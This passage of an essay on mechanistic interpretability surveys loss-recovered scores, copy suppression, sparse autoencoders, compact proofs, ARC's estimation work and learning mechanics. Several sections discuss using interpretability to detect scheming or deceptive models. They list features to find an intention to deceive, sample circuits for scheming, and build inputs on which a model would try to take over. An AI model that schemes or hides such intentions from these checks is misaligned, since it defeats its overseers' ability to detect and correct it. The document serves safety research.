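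Greenblatt had the same complaint about "French neurons", which are active on French text. He said there are probably many of them, and they can't all be doing the same thing. Much of a neuron's usefulness to the model may then lie in how its actual activation differs from what the label "responds to French" would predict. Nanda agreed that there were several such neurons, some far more important than others. He had offered them as evidence that models contain structure, and did not regard the label as a full explanation.

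### The copy-suppression head

Nanda's best example of a component explained on all kinds of text was an attention head in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which Nanda worked on, found that the head mainly stops the model from repeating itself. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. The head detects that prediction, attends to the "love" in the prompt and lowers that word's score, so "war" becomes more likely.

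The head's weights support this. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change every token's score if it attended to a given token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose scores fell most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.7% of the vocabulary it would attend most to that same token.

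To find out how much of the head's behaviour this covers, they removed everything else the head does. They kept only what it read from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' scores. They then measured how far the model's predicted probabilities had moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

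effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left) ÷ (divergence with the head ablated)

This has the same form as the fraction of loss recovered, and it came to 76.9%. The same head gets quite different scores under other measures and stricter accounts:

| Account of the head | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression | Change in probabilities | 76.9% |
| Copy suppression | Net change in loss | 82% |
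| Copy suppression | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention worked out only from the model's prediction of each token | Change in probabilities | 25% |
| The same, with related words and a fitted correction for every token | Change in probabilities | 61% |

If the account makes the loss too high on one word and too low on the next, the two errors cancel in the net change in loss, whereas the absolute change counts both. This matters for a head that hurts the model's predictions almost as often as it helps them. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* reports a related weakness in Redwood's method, which can pass a false hypothesis when effects cancel out.

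The bottom two rows show tests of how the head decides where to attend. For the 76.9% score, McDougall and colleagues left the head's real attention in place for the tokens they kept, so they did not have to explain how strongly the head attends to each. When they worked out the attention from the prediction alone, the score fell to 25%. They raised it to 61% by including related words, such as "Berkeley" for "keley", and by fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary, which they did not explain. In the dialogue, Nanda gave the figures as 77% and, for a more specific explanation, 30–40%. Shlegeris said he would not call 30–40% a complete explanation, and that the standard might have to be "many nines of reliability".

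Two findings suggest that the account is right about what the head does. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, copy suppression explains 88% of its effect. Most of the worst failures of the stricter account involved capitalised words, which suggests that the account missed some instances of copy suppression, not that the head also does something else. But McDougall and colleagues found that their ablations also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. None of those heads scored as high as 76.9%, but almost any head would evidently get part of that score.

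### Whether the missing part matters

Nanda's main reply to the 99% argument was that GPT-4 is not 1% better than GPT-3.5 everywhere. He thought much of the safety-relevant difference comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets something right and GPT-3.5 gets it wrong. He suspected the same of most of the difference, and recalled a study that found this pattern in much smaller models.

In the invented figures, the average gap of 0.1 could come entirely from 5% of the words, if the smaller model's loss on each of those is higher by 2.0. Suppose that on those words the ablated loss is 7.0, the smaller model's loss is 4.0 and the large model's is 2.0. An explanation that recovers 80% of the difference between the ablated loss and the large model's has a loss of 3.0, which preserves half of the large model's lead over the smaller one. The explanation doesn't need to recover 99% on these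 words, but researchers do have to find them and explain how the large model predicts them better than the smaller one.

Greenblatt accepted the principle and offered an example. If GPT-4 solves 50% of a set of interview-level programming problems and GPT-3.5 solves 20%, an explanation that kept the score at 40% would be impressive. He expected this to be hard for much the same reason that reaching 98% on web text is hard, which is that writing a program draws on so much of the model. Shlegeris proposed a similar test, in which researchers would use an explanation derived from a large model to bring a small model 80% of the way to the large one's results. Both expected such an attempt to fail. The published circuits for single behaviours do not pass this test either, because they explain things that small models already do well, such as choosing "Mary" or closing a quotation mark.

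Nanda also argued that ablation itself disturbs a model, for instance by changing the overall size of the activations. Some of the missing loss might then be due to this disturbance and not to a gap in the explanation. Shlegeris asked why anyone should assume so, when the obvious alternative is that the explanation is wrong.

Such disturbance does happen. McDougall and colleagues traced 39% of the self-repair in the Mary-and-John task to copy suppression, because once the name-mover heads stop predicting a name there is nothing left to suppress. The disturbance can push the score either way. If it raises the loss of the model running on the explanation, the score is too low. If it raises L_ablated, which sets the zero point, the score is too high, as Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4. If other parts compensate for the ablation, L_ablated is too low, and so is the score.

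Redwood's induction experiments help somewhat in telling whether a low score comes from a bad explanation or from the disturbance that substitution causes. The researchers refined their hypothesis in stages without changing the substitution method, and the score rose from 35% to 62%, then to 76% and 91%. Much of the missing loss therefore came from information that the model used but the first hypothesis left out. However, a looser hypothesis also replaces less of the network and so disturbs it less, which could explain some of the improvement. A better check, which Greenblatt supported in theory, would be to retrain the rest of the model around the explanation and measure how much of the loss is recovered.

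John Wentworth, commenting on the dialogue, thought that researchers should look for a small set of variables that nearly determines an outcome, rather than a full mechanism. In most sciences, he argued, such a set exists, and once scientists have found it they can ignore everything else. Finding such variables inside a network would be progress even if nobody knew how the network used them, because it would rule out whole classes of explanation. This approach reduces the work but not the precision required. Wentworth called 99% a reasonable rule of thumb and said that some cases might need many more nines.

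Rohin Shah replied that circuit research already looks for small sets of parts, and that the difficulty is reaching 99% while keeping the sets small. Wentworth said that researchers should keep investigating whatever their explanation leaves over until they reach 99%. Shah said that people had tried this and had to include a large fraction of the model. He suspected that the networks themselves are messy, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods. Shah was also not convinced that useful applications need 99%. They did not settle whether the networks or the methods are at fault, which is the main question for anyone who wants a complete account, because better methods would help only if Wentworth is right.

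### Listing every feature

Sparse autoencoders encouraged the hope that researchers could check a model's safety without explaining how it computes its answers. If they could list every feature in the model, they could check that none stood for something dangerous, such as an intention to deceive. This approach is called enumerative safety. Nanda was fairly pessimistic about it and thought it would need something like 99.9% coverage. Shlegeris replied that there probably isn't a single threshold, and that what matters is how much finding no dangerous features should raise confidence in the model's safety, given how much of the model the list covers.

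A calculation illustrates his point. Suppose that a dangerous model contains one dangerous feature, that it is equally likely to be any of the model's features, and that a reviewer would recognise it if it were listed. If the list covers 90% of the features, the reviewer will miss the dangerous one a tenth of the time. Finding nothing dangerous on the list then cuts the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of ten, or by a factor of a thousand if the list covers 99.9%. Someone who initially thought the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous would lower that to about 1% in the first case and 0.01% in the second.

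All three assumptions are generous. A dangerous feature that is rarely active is less likely to be on the list than a common one, because an autoencoder learns from its training text and has room for a limited number of directions. Reviewers may also misread what is listed. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an automated test gave a high score to the explanation that it responded to every "stop". They warn that such mistakes become more serious as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

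The list also leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues measured this as the squared error of the approximation, divided by the error of always guessing the average activations. They fitted a formula to autoencoders of many sizes trained on GPT-4. It has one term that shrinks as the dictionary grows and another that depends only on k, the number of directions active at once:

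error that remains at any dictionary size = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

With 128 active directions, the formula gives a minimum error of about 18%, however large the dictionary. It gives an error of about 34% for a dictionary of 131,000 directions and 23% for one of 16 million, so making the dictionary 128 times larger removes about a third of the error. Allowing more active directions lowers the minimum error only slowly and makes the explanation of each word longer. Larger language models also needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error.

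How much this matters depends on what makes up the remaining 18%. Gao and colleagues suggest that it might be unstructured noise, which no list would need to include, or that the activations might contain other kinds of structure. In the second case, a dictionary of this type would omit something real however large it became. At 16 million directions, the error as a whole makes GPT-4's predictions worse, but this doesn't show which part of the error is responsible. Greenblatt worried that a decomposition could look good enough to researchers while the part it left out hid almost anything.

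An accurate list of features might still miss a danger. In a comment on the dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty quantities, such as size, furriness and length of tail, and its second half draws whatever those quantities describe. An autoencoder trained on the second half might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", although that half doesn't use those concepts. Setting the fifty quantities to suit a unicorn would make the network draw one, even if none had appeared in its training. If language models work this way, a list of the combinations that came up in training could be accurate and still omit a new and dangerous one. A commenter called nostalgebraist replied that language models differ because they can do a vast number of tasks and do roughly one at a time. An autoencoder too small to represent every combination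 may then represent each task by the variables the model actually uses.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, suggested that a full list may be unnecessary. If scheming changed at least 1% of a model's circuits, and researchers could recognise a scheming circuit, then examining a few hundred circuits at random should be enough. With 300, the chance of finding no scheming circuit would be about 5%. This answers the worry about a single hidden feature well if scheming is that widespread. But researchers can only sample circuits that their methods can find, so it offers no protection against scheming in the unexplained part of the model.

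Greenblatt doubted that even explaining 100% of a model would rule out scheming. The explanation might be an enormous program in which every variable made sense, but whose parts could still interact to produce scheming that no reader foresaw. Even if the research went well, he did not expect its evidence to make him more than ten times as confident that a model was not scheming. He thought it could be much easier to catch a model that does scheme, because a good understanding of its internals might help researchers construct an input on which it would try to take over.

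## Compressed explanations, proofs and estimates

A network's own weights, treated as an explanation of it, recover 100% of its loss. A perfect score therefore does not show that anyone has explained the network, and researchers also need to measure how much an explanation simplifies. One proposal is to measure its length. An explanation would then count as finished when it is much shorter than what it explains and leaves little out. Researchers could in principle compute both the length and the amount left out, but they disagree about which length to measure.

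### Counting bits

The description length of an explanation is the number of bits it takes to state the explanation, plus the bits it takes to correct whatever the explanation gets wrong:

description length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

Suppose a network answers yes or no to a million different questions. Listing its answers takes a million bits. A 500-bit rule agrees with the network on all but 1,000 questions. Identifying one question in a million takes about 20 bits, so listing the exceptions takes about 20,000 bits, for a total of 20,500. A more detailed rule takes 5,000 bits but has only 100 exceptions, for a total of 7,000. The second rule is the better explanation, even though it is ten times as long as the first, because the rule and its exceptions together take fewer bits.

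This way of choosing an explanation is the minimum description length principle from statistics. Unlike the fraction of loss recovered, it determines when to stop adding detail. A detail belongs in the explanation if it removes more bits from the corrections than it adds to the rule.

Length is only one kind of simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish it from parsimony, which is the number of things an explanation mentions, and from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that could generate the explanation. These three measures can rank the same explanations differently. Parsimony is the crudest because it counts an intricate part the same as a trivial one. Description length also depends on the reader, since someone who doesn't know what a cosine is needs a much longer account of the addition network.

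A zip file still does very well by this measure because it is short and needs no corrections. The zip program only replaces repeated strings with references to an earlier occurrence, and such accidental repetitions mean nothing to a reader. Some researchers have tried to repair the measure by also counting how hard the parts are to understand, and others by changing what the explanation is supposed to shorten.

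### Adding the cost of understanding the parts

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, take the first approach. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, to describe a network both as a diagram of boxes and wires and as the function that each box computes. A researcher may redraw the diagram in any way that leaves the network's overall function unchanged.

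An interpretation then gives each box a description in human terms. Gauderis and colleagues require the description to be detailed enough for someone to rebuild the box's function from it, to within a chosen tolerance. This rules out calling a box "a mathematical function", which is true but useless. The requirement is also stricter than matching only the network's outputs, because every box has to match.

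They prove that the length of the full explanation is at most the sum of three costs:

length of the explanation ≤ length of the diagram + length of the functions in the boxes + cost of translating those functions into human terms

A computer can add up the first two. The third depends on the reader, and it is where a zip file would do badly.

Their worked example is a small classifier that reads 64 numbers and gives scores to two animals and two colours. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each box or wire.

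| How the classifier is drawn | Boxes and wires | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Three boxes, with the colour box also reading a signal from the animal side | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| Three boxes, with animals and colours separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The shortest version is also the one a person would want, since it shows that the network judges animals and colours separately.

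A shorter diagram may contain boxes that are harder to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues show that redrawing a diagram lowers the three-part sum only if it saves more bits than it adds to the translation. They can guarantee that every compression lowers the sum if the code used to count bits gives shorter lengths to networks whose parts are easier to interpret.

This moves the difficulty to choosing the code, because anyone who had such a code would already know how to rank networks by how understandable they are. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the code in their own example does not meet the condition. They add that their theorems don't assume networks are understandable, and that if compression with a suitable code failed, the failure would be a sign that the network has no simpler interpretation. The guarantee also applies to an upper limit on the explanation's length, which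 can fall without the explanation getting shorter. The framework has not yet been tested on a trained network, and some researchers argue that networks trained on real-world data cannot be compressed very far under any code.

### Shortening the calculation instead of the weights

Jason Gross, who led the work on compact proofs, takes the second approach. In an online exchange, Lucius Bushnaq had objected to treating the balance between length and accuracy as a central issue. He wrote that he wanted a basic understanding of combustion engines, not a description of every plate and cable in a Toyota Corolla. Gross replied that an explanation should shorten the complete record of running the network on every piece of its training data, rather than the list of weights.

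A short description of a calculation does not necessarily reduce the work of carrying it out. "Add the whole numbers from 1 to 100" is a short instruction, but following it takes 99 additions. The formula 100 × 101 ÷ 2 is not much better as a description, but it reduces the work to one multiplication and one division by using the fact that the numbers pair off into equal sums. A network's weights are like the instruction. They determine everything the network does, but finding out how often it is right requires carrying out the calculation, and zipping the weights does not remove any steps.

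Gross applied this to the car as well. Once a seventeenth-century scholar learns that a spark can jump between two pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands, a frame-by-frame account of a moving Corolla would eventually convince the scholar that such a car can move. The remaining task is to make the account short enough for the scholar to grasp all at once. For a neural network, the basic facts are additions and multiplications, which everybody already accepts, so on this view understanding a network consists entirely of shortening the account.

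An explanation could then be as long as the weights, or longer, and still be far shorter than the record. Gross's proposal also gives researchers an exact quantity to measure, because a mathematical proof about a network's behaviour is an explanation whose length they can count.

### Proving that a network finds the largest number

A compact proof establishes a bound on a model's performance and takes much less computation to check than running the model on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote such proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these models from different random starts, and another 604 on sequences of other lengths. Each has a single attention head and no neurons. The 151 models averaged 99.92% accuracy.

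The researchers first worked out the mechanism by ordinary methods. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. It gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so in the sequence 3, 50, 17, 47 it gives about 98% of its attention to 50. Copying any number above about 7 raises that number's score more than any other's. The order of the sequence and the one route through the model that bypasses the head have little effect.

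Each proof shows that a particular model's accuracy is at least some figure. The first part is a general argument that, for any model of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a result higher than the true accuracy. The second part is a record of that calculation for the model in question. This record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues estimated a proof's length by counting arithmetic operations. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no calculation, and proving the exact accuracy takes the longest one.

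Most proofs in between assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues give the unexplained parts whichever values would most reduce the model's performance, whereas Wang and colleagues replaced the unexplained heads of GPT-2 small with their average outputs.

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the mechanism.

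The proof only has to check sequences made of the largest number, the last number and one other, because an attention head outputs a weighted average of the information it reads. If the model gets 3, 50, 3, 47 and 17, 50, 17, 47 right in every order that keeps 47 last, it must also get 3, 50, 17, 47 right, because mixing the 3 with the 17 produces something in between. There are at most 64 × 64 × 64 = 262,144 distinct combinations, and for each one the proof assumes the least favourable order.

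**Checking two numbers at a time.** The model's attention to a number depends on that number's size and very little on which number comes last. The proof can therefore group all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst of them. It also splits sums whose parts depend on different numbers and finds the worst case for each part separately.

Bounding the parts of a sum separately can give a very loose bound. Suppose one part of a score is 0 when the largest number is 20 and 10 when it is 30, and another part is 10 and 0 in the same two cases. The total is always 10, but adding the worst case of each part gives 0, which no input could produce. Gross and colleagues recover most of the loss by moving the second part's average for each largest number into the first part before taking the worst cases. In the example, the first part becomes 10 in both cases and the second becomes 0.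 They knew where to use this trick because they knew which quantities hardly vary.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without moving the averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Two at a time, with attention simplified to depend only on size | 2²² | 67.5% |

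The proof with three numbers is about four million times shorter than the full check and loses less than five percentage points. This is a very good trade-off, and it takes only a little understanding of how the model works. The next step is much less favourable, since it makes the proof only 16 times shorter and loses another 25 points. Simplifying the attention further saved no operations on models this small.

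### What the proofs measure

Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of writing the proof for each of the 151 models. To measure how much understanding a proof uses, they counted the quantities left free by the structure the proof assumes. The full check leaves 2³⁰, one for each of the 64 scores on each input. The proof with three numbers leaves about 2¹⁴, and the shorter ones leave 2¹² or 2¹³. Proofs that left less unexplained tended to be shorter, as Gross's account of understanding predicts.

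For proofs of the same length, a better explanation also gave a tighter guarantee. The claim that attention depends only on size fit some of the 151 models more closely than others, and proofs that relied on the claim generally gave tighter guarantees for the models it fit better. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee.

Unlike the fraction of loss recovered, this method of grading explanations doesn't depend on a choice of ablation, because a proof must allow for the worst case. It also gives no credit for errors that happen to cancel. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four families of interpretability methods and judged compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities of a good explanation.

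The results are modest in other ways. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length at which they could still check every input. They could not shorten the part of the proof about copying without multiplying out the matrices involved, and they think this is partly because they don't understand how the matrices copy. They had already come to understand the models by ordinary methods and used the proofs to measure that understanding, and they report that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight about the models.

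### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to a shorter proof was noise. The table that sets each model's attention is the product of several matrices, and it consists almost entirely of one pattern, a preference for larger numbers. That pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest, so replacing the table with the pattern alone causes little error. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by making the same replacement in each matrix separately, without ever multiplying the matrices together. But the small errors in each matrix could, in the worst case, reinforce one another, and the resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed nothing.

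When many small errors add up, the worst case can be far larger than the typical total. For example, 10,000 errors of 0.01 add up to 100 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 1 if their signs are random. To rule out the larger total, a proof needs a reason why the errors don't line up, and if they are random, there is no particular reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short explanation of this exists. Similarly, the limits that Yip and colleagues proved on the error of the addition networks were far above the error they measured.

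A guarantee is also much weaker than an estimate from testing. Running one of the 151 models on 10,000 random sequences would typically put its accuracy at 99.92%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, while the best proof that uses most of the mechanism guarantees 70%. But the proof cannot be wrong, and it depends on the mechanism. Gross and colleagues suggest giving up certainty to keep the dependence on the mechanism, by reasoning about typical cases instead of worst cases.

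### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, has pursued this weaker target for several years. Its work starts from a 2022 paper by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu on the presumption of independence, the practice of treating two things as unrelated until somebody finds a connection between them.

For example, suppose you toss three fair coins. One condition holds if coins 1 and 2 both land heads, and another holds if coins 1 and 3 both do. Each has probability 1/4, so if you treat them as unrelated, the estimated probability that both hold is 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. Someone may then point out that both depend on coin 1. They hold together exactly when all three coins land heads, so the probability is 1/8. The first estimate was reasonable given what was known at the time, and the new fact improved it. A proof cannot be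 revised in this way, because its conclusion must hold whatever is discovered later.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why such estimates might matter for safety. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The catastrophe then occurs on about one input in 10¹⁸, so a tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see it happen. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately, using about three million inputs in all, and multiply the three estimates.

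ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network rather than from a sample of its behaviour. Suppose a rough analysis gives an average output of 0, and a researcher then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only by 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, because there is no structural reason to think the other inputs behave the same way. This keeps the estimate from relying on a regularity that nobody has explained, though it looks obtuse.

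The standard ARC has set itself is to match random sampling at equal computing cost. If a researcher can afford to run a network N times, the average of the results has an expected squared error of

(variance of the network's output) ÷ N

ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights, that lets a mechanistic estimator do at least as well in the same time. As first stated, the conjecture was trivial, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore requires the estimator to handle a question chosen at random from a whole family of questions about the network.

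One argument for the conjecture starts with a circuit that reads 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough analysis suggests an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that sampling would reveal after about 10,000 runs. A gap that large cannot be chance, so something in the circuit must account for it. Two parts may share an input, as the two conditions shared a coin, and the explanation can include this. Or only the first 10 bits may matter, and the output happens to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. Nothing explains the 49% in that case, but the explanation can identify which bits matter, and the estimator can then check all 1,024 combinations. Either way, the estimator needs less work than sampling. If it were limited to 512 runs, though, it would do only slightly better than sampling, which is why ARC aims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects to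 do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

ARC expects this kind of explanation to be a formal object, possibly as large as the network and as hard to read. An algorithm would use it to produce a number, which the people in charge would get without an understanding of the network. This still fits Gross's idea of compression, because the explanation shortens the calculation even though it does not shorten the weights. But it drops the requirement that a person can follow the result. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 article about a collection of very small networks, describes the approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but perhaps not "interpretability".

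### Networks with random weights

ARC's clearest success is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks made only of layers of neurons, with random weights. It estimates each network's average output over random inputs from its weights, without running it on any input.

For the first step, suppose that a neuron multiplies one input by 3 and another by 4, adds the results, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If each input independently follows a standard bell curve, the total follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. A known formula then gives the neuron's average output as 5 ÷ √(2π), or about 2.0. The first layer's average outputs determine the average totals in the second layer, and so on through the last layer.

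The later steps are only approximate, because neurons that read the same inputs are correlated and the totals after the first layer no longer follow exact bell curves. Wu and colleagues therefore also track cumulants, which begin with the averages and the correlations between pairs of neurons. Later cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. Stopping at order K leaves a squared error that shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons in a layer. Wide layers help because each total sums many small contributions, which brings it closer to a bell curve.

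For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently strict accuracy target, they prove that their best algorithm needs about n times less computing than sampling does. The proof covers neurons that apply a polynomial, but the experiments used ReLU neurons, which turn negative inputs into zero. With 256 neurons per layer, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked cumulants up to the fourth order did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that has not been seriously optimised.

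The method did best on rare events. Using as much computing power as it takes to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would almost always contain no such event, giving an estimate of zero. ARC cares about this situation, in which a model almost never does something terrible.

These results bear on the noise that Gross and colleagues could not overcome. Random weights are pure noise, and Wu and colleagues show that its effects can be followed through several layers with little computation if the estimate only has to be right on average. When they left out two refinements that their analysis of the errors had suggested, the error stopped shrinking as the layers got wider.

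But a network with random weights has no mechanism to discover, so the result is little evidence about whether anyone can explain a trained one. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants may matter a great deal, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates some extra advice for the estimator each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. Wu and colleagues also tried to train a small network on their estimates instead of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates get worse once the weights are no longer random.

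Real-world inputs are a further difficulty. A formula describes a bell curve, but nobody has a formula for the text that people type into a chatbot, and ARC says it still needs a way to handle such inputs. ARC's methods have done as well as sampling on random networks and on several purely mathematical problems, which are also random. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for such problems, including counting the solutions of random logical formulas.

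### Small trained networks that resist explanation

For networks that have learned something, the best evidence comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, whose models have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC has studied one family most closely. These networks read a sequence of numbers one at a time, update a short list of activations after each, and at the end report the position of the second-largest number. ARC regards an explanation of such a network as an estimate of its accuracy, and judges it in two ways. One is the comparison with sampling. The other, surprise accounting, is a form of description length:

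total surprise = surprise in the steps of the explanation + surprise that remains once the explanation is known

Surprise is measured in bits. Checking that a weight is positive adds one bit if the weight was equally likely to be negative. ARC counts an explanation as full understanding if its total surprise is at most the number of bits of selection that training applied. For example, if only one random network in 2⁴⁰ performs as well as the trained one, training has applied 40 bits of selection.

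The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and picks out the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive multipliers a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions the network is always right, provided that the correct multiplier is the larger. In the other two it would always be right if the multipliers were equal, and they match to within about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only in a sliver of the plane, and the sliver's width implies an error rate of one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

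The surprise adds up as follows:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and the sizes of four of them
- 4 bits for which multiplier is larger in each of four regions
- 22 bits for two near-equalities, each to one part in 2¹¹

The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make the multipliers nearly equal. ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding.

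The method effectively checks every region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the calculation. The next network ARC analysed has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC kept the checks manageable by finding approximate symmetries that let one check stand for several. The resulting estimate roughly matches sampling, and ARC says, with some doubt, that it more or less fully understands the network.

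The approach fails for a network with 432 weights and 16 neurons that takes sequences of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC did find meaningful parts in this network. One neuron holds the largest number seen up to the previous step (or zero, if none was positive), and a second holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the first neuron goes 0, 0.5, 1.2 and the second goes 0.5, 0.7, 0. Three more neurons combine these into quantities that depend on the largest number overall and the largest number with one position left out. Comparing these two maximums is useful because leaving out a position lowers the maximum only if that position holds the largest number, and the new maximum is then the second-largest.

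By many of the standards that researchers apply to language models, this would be a good circuit. ARC used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the handmade network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, so the trained one must work at least partly in some other way. Most of the remaining 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that ARC could not untangle. ARC's descriptions of the other five are also approximate, and it has no account of how the errors build up. It therefore has no estimate of the trained network's accuracy that competes with simply running the network, and it says that producing one would be a major research breakthrough.

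ARC posed this as a public challenge in January 2026. Participants described the roles of several more neurons, and one of them found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt the network's accuracy. Their descriptions came largely from watching the network run, whereas ARC wants someone to deduce the same relationships from the weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk about these networks at the end of August 2026, ARC's Jacob Hilton (2026) still called the target surprisingly difficult.

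ARC argues that fully understanding a language model practically requires fully understanding these networks, since language models can easily do the same tasks. The argument is strong but not conclusive. A network with 16 neurons has to fit its method into very little space, and a larger one may keep its parts more separate, as Gao and colleagues found when they made their sparse models larger without adding nonzero weights. But no one has yet produced a larger trained network whose accuracy can be estimated from its weights with as little computation as sampling requires, except on tasks such as modular addition, for which researchers already knew a formula.

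## Predictive laws of learning

ARC struggled with its 16-neuron network because it had to work out what each neuron in that particular network was doing. Some researchers want to set such details aside and find a few quantitative laws that hold across many networks and predict how a network will train, how well it will perform, and what its internal representations will look like. They want laws like Boyle's, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume without describing individual molecules. Boyle found it in measurements long before anyone could explain it.

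On this proposal, researchers will understand neural networks when they have laws for the important quantities and can derive those laws from the basic facts of training. They would not need a list of any network's circuits.

### The case for learning mechanics

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by Simon, Kunin and colleagues, is the fullest statement of the proposal. They call the theory learning mechanics, after the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects. During training, a network's weights move step by step, and the slope of the loss acts as the force. Researchers know the equations of motion, because engineers write the rule that updates the weights, and researchers can record every weight at every step. The theory is hard to develop because an enormous number of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the training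 data.

Simon and colleagues point to five lines of research as evidence that a theory is emerging anyway, and compare each with a method that has worked in physics:

| Line of evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that theorists can solve exactly | Networks without nonlinear steps | The hydrogen atom |
| Simplifying limits | Layers with infinitely many neurons | A gas with infinitely many particles |
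| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | The laws of Boyle and Kepler |
| Theories of the settings that engineers choose | Learning rates that carry over from small networks to large ones | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a flow is turbulent |
| Universal behaviour | Different architectures that learn nearly the same function | Different materials that behave alike at a phase transition |

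The work on very wide networks is the most directly relevant to interpretability. As the number of neurons per layer grows without limit, training follows one of two patterns, depending on how much the designer scales down the network's output at the start. With the milder scaling, each weight hardly moves, and the combined changes alter the output but leave the internal representations as they were. With the stronger scaling, the weights move further, and groups of neurons specialise in different features of the data. A calculation made before training can therefore predict whether such a network will learn features, though not which ones.

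The same analysis has already helped engineers choose learning rates. The best learning rate for a transformer normally falls as the model gets wider. Theorists worked out a way to scale the network that keeps the best rate nearly constant, so engineers can find that rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

The evidence for universal behaviour is more mixed. Image generators with different architectures can produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise, and the representations inside language and vision models become more alike as the models improve. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge recent work in which this apparent convergence depended crucially on how researchers measured similarity.

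Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. "Fundamental" means the theory should start from the rules of training, so any assumption about what trained weights look like is only a stopgap. "Comprehensive" means it should cover training, representations and final weights in a single picture, without having to describe everything. They write that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world, and of little use.

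They use "humble" to mean that the theory should have stated limits, and they expect it to break down in many small or handcrafted networks. Circuit research is almost the reverse, since the smallest networks are the easiest to explain and the work gets harder with size. Learning mechanics probably doesn't cover ARC's tiny networks, but it may eventually cover the largest language models.

### A scaling law and its corrections

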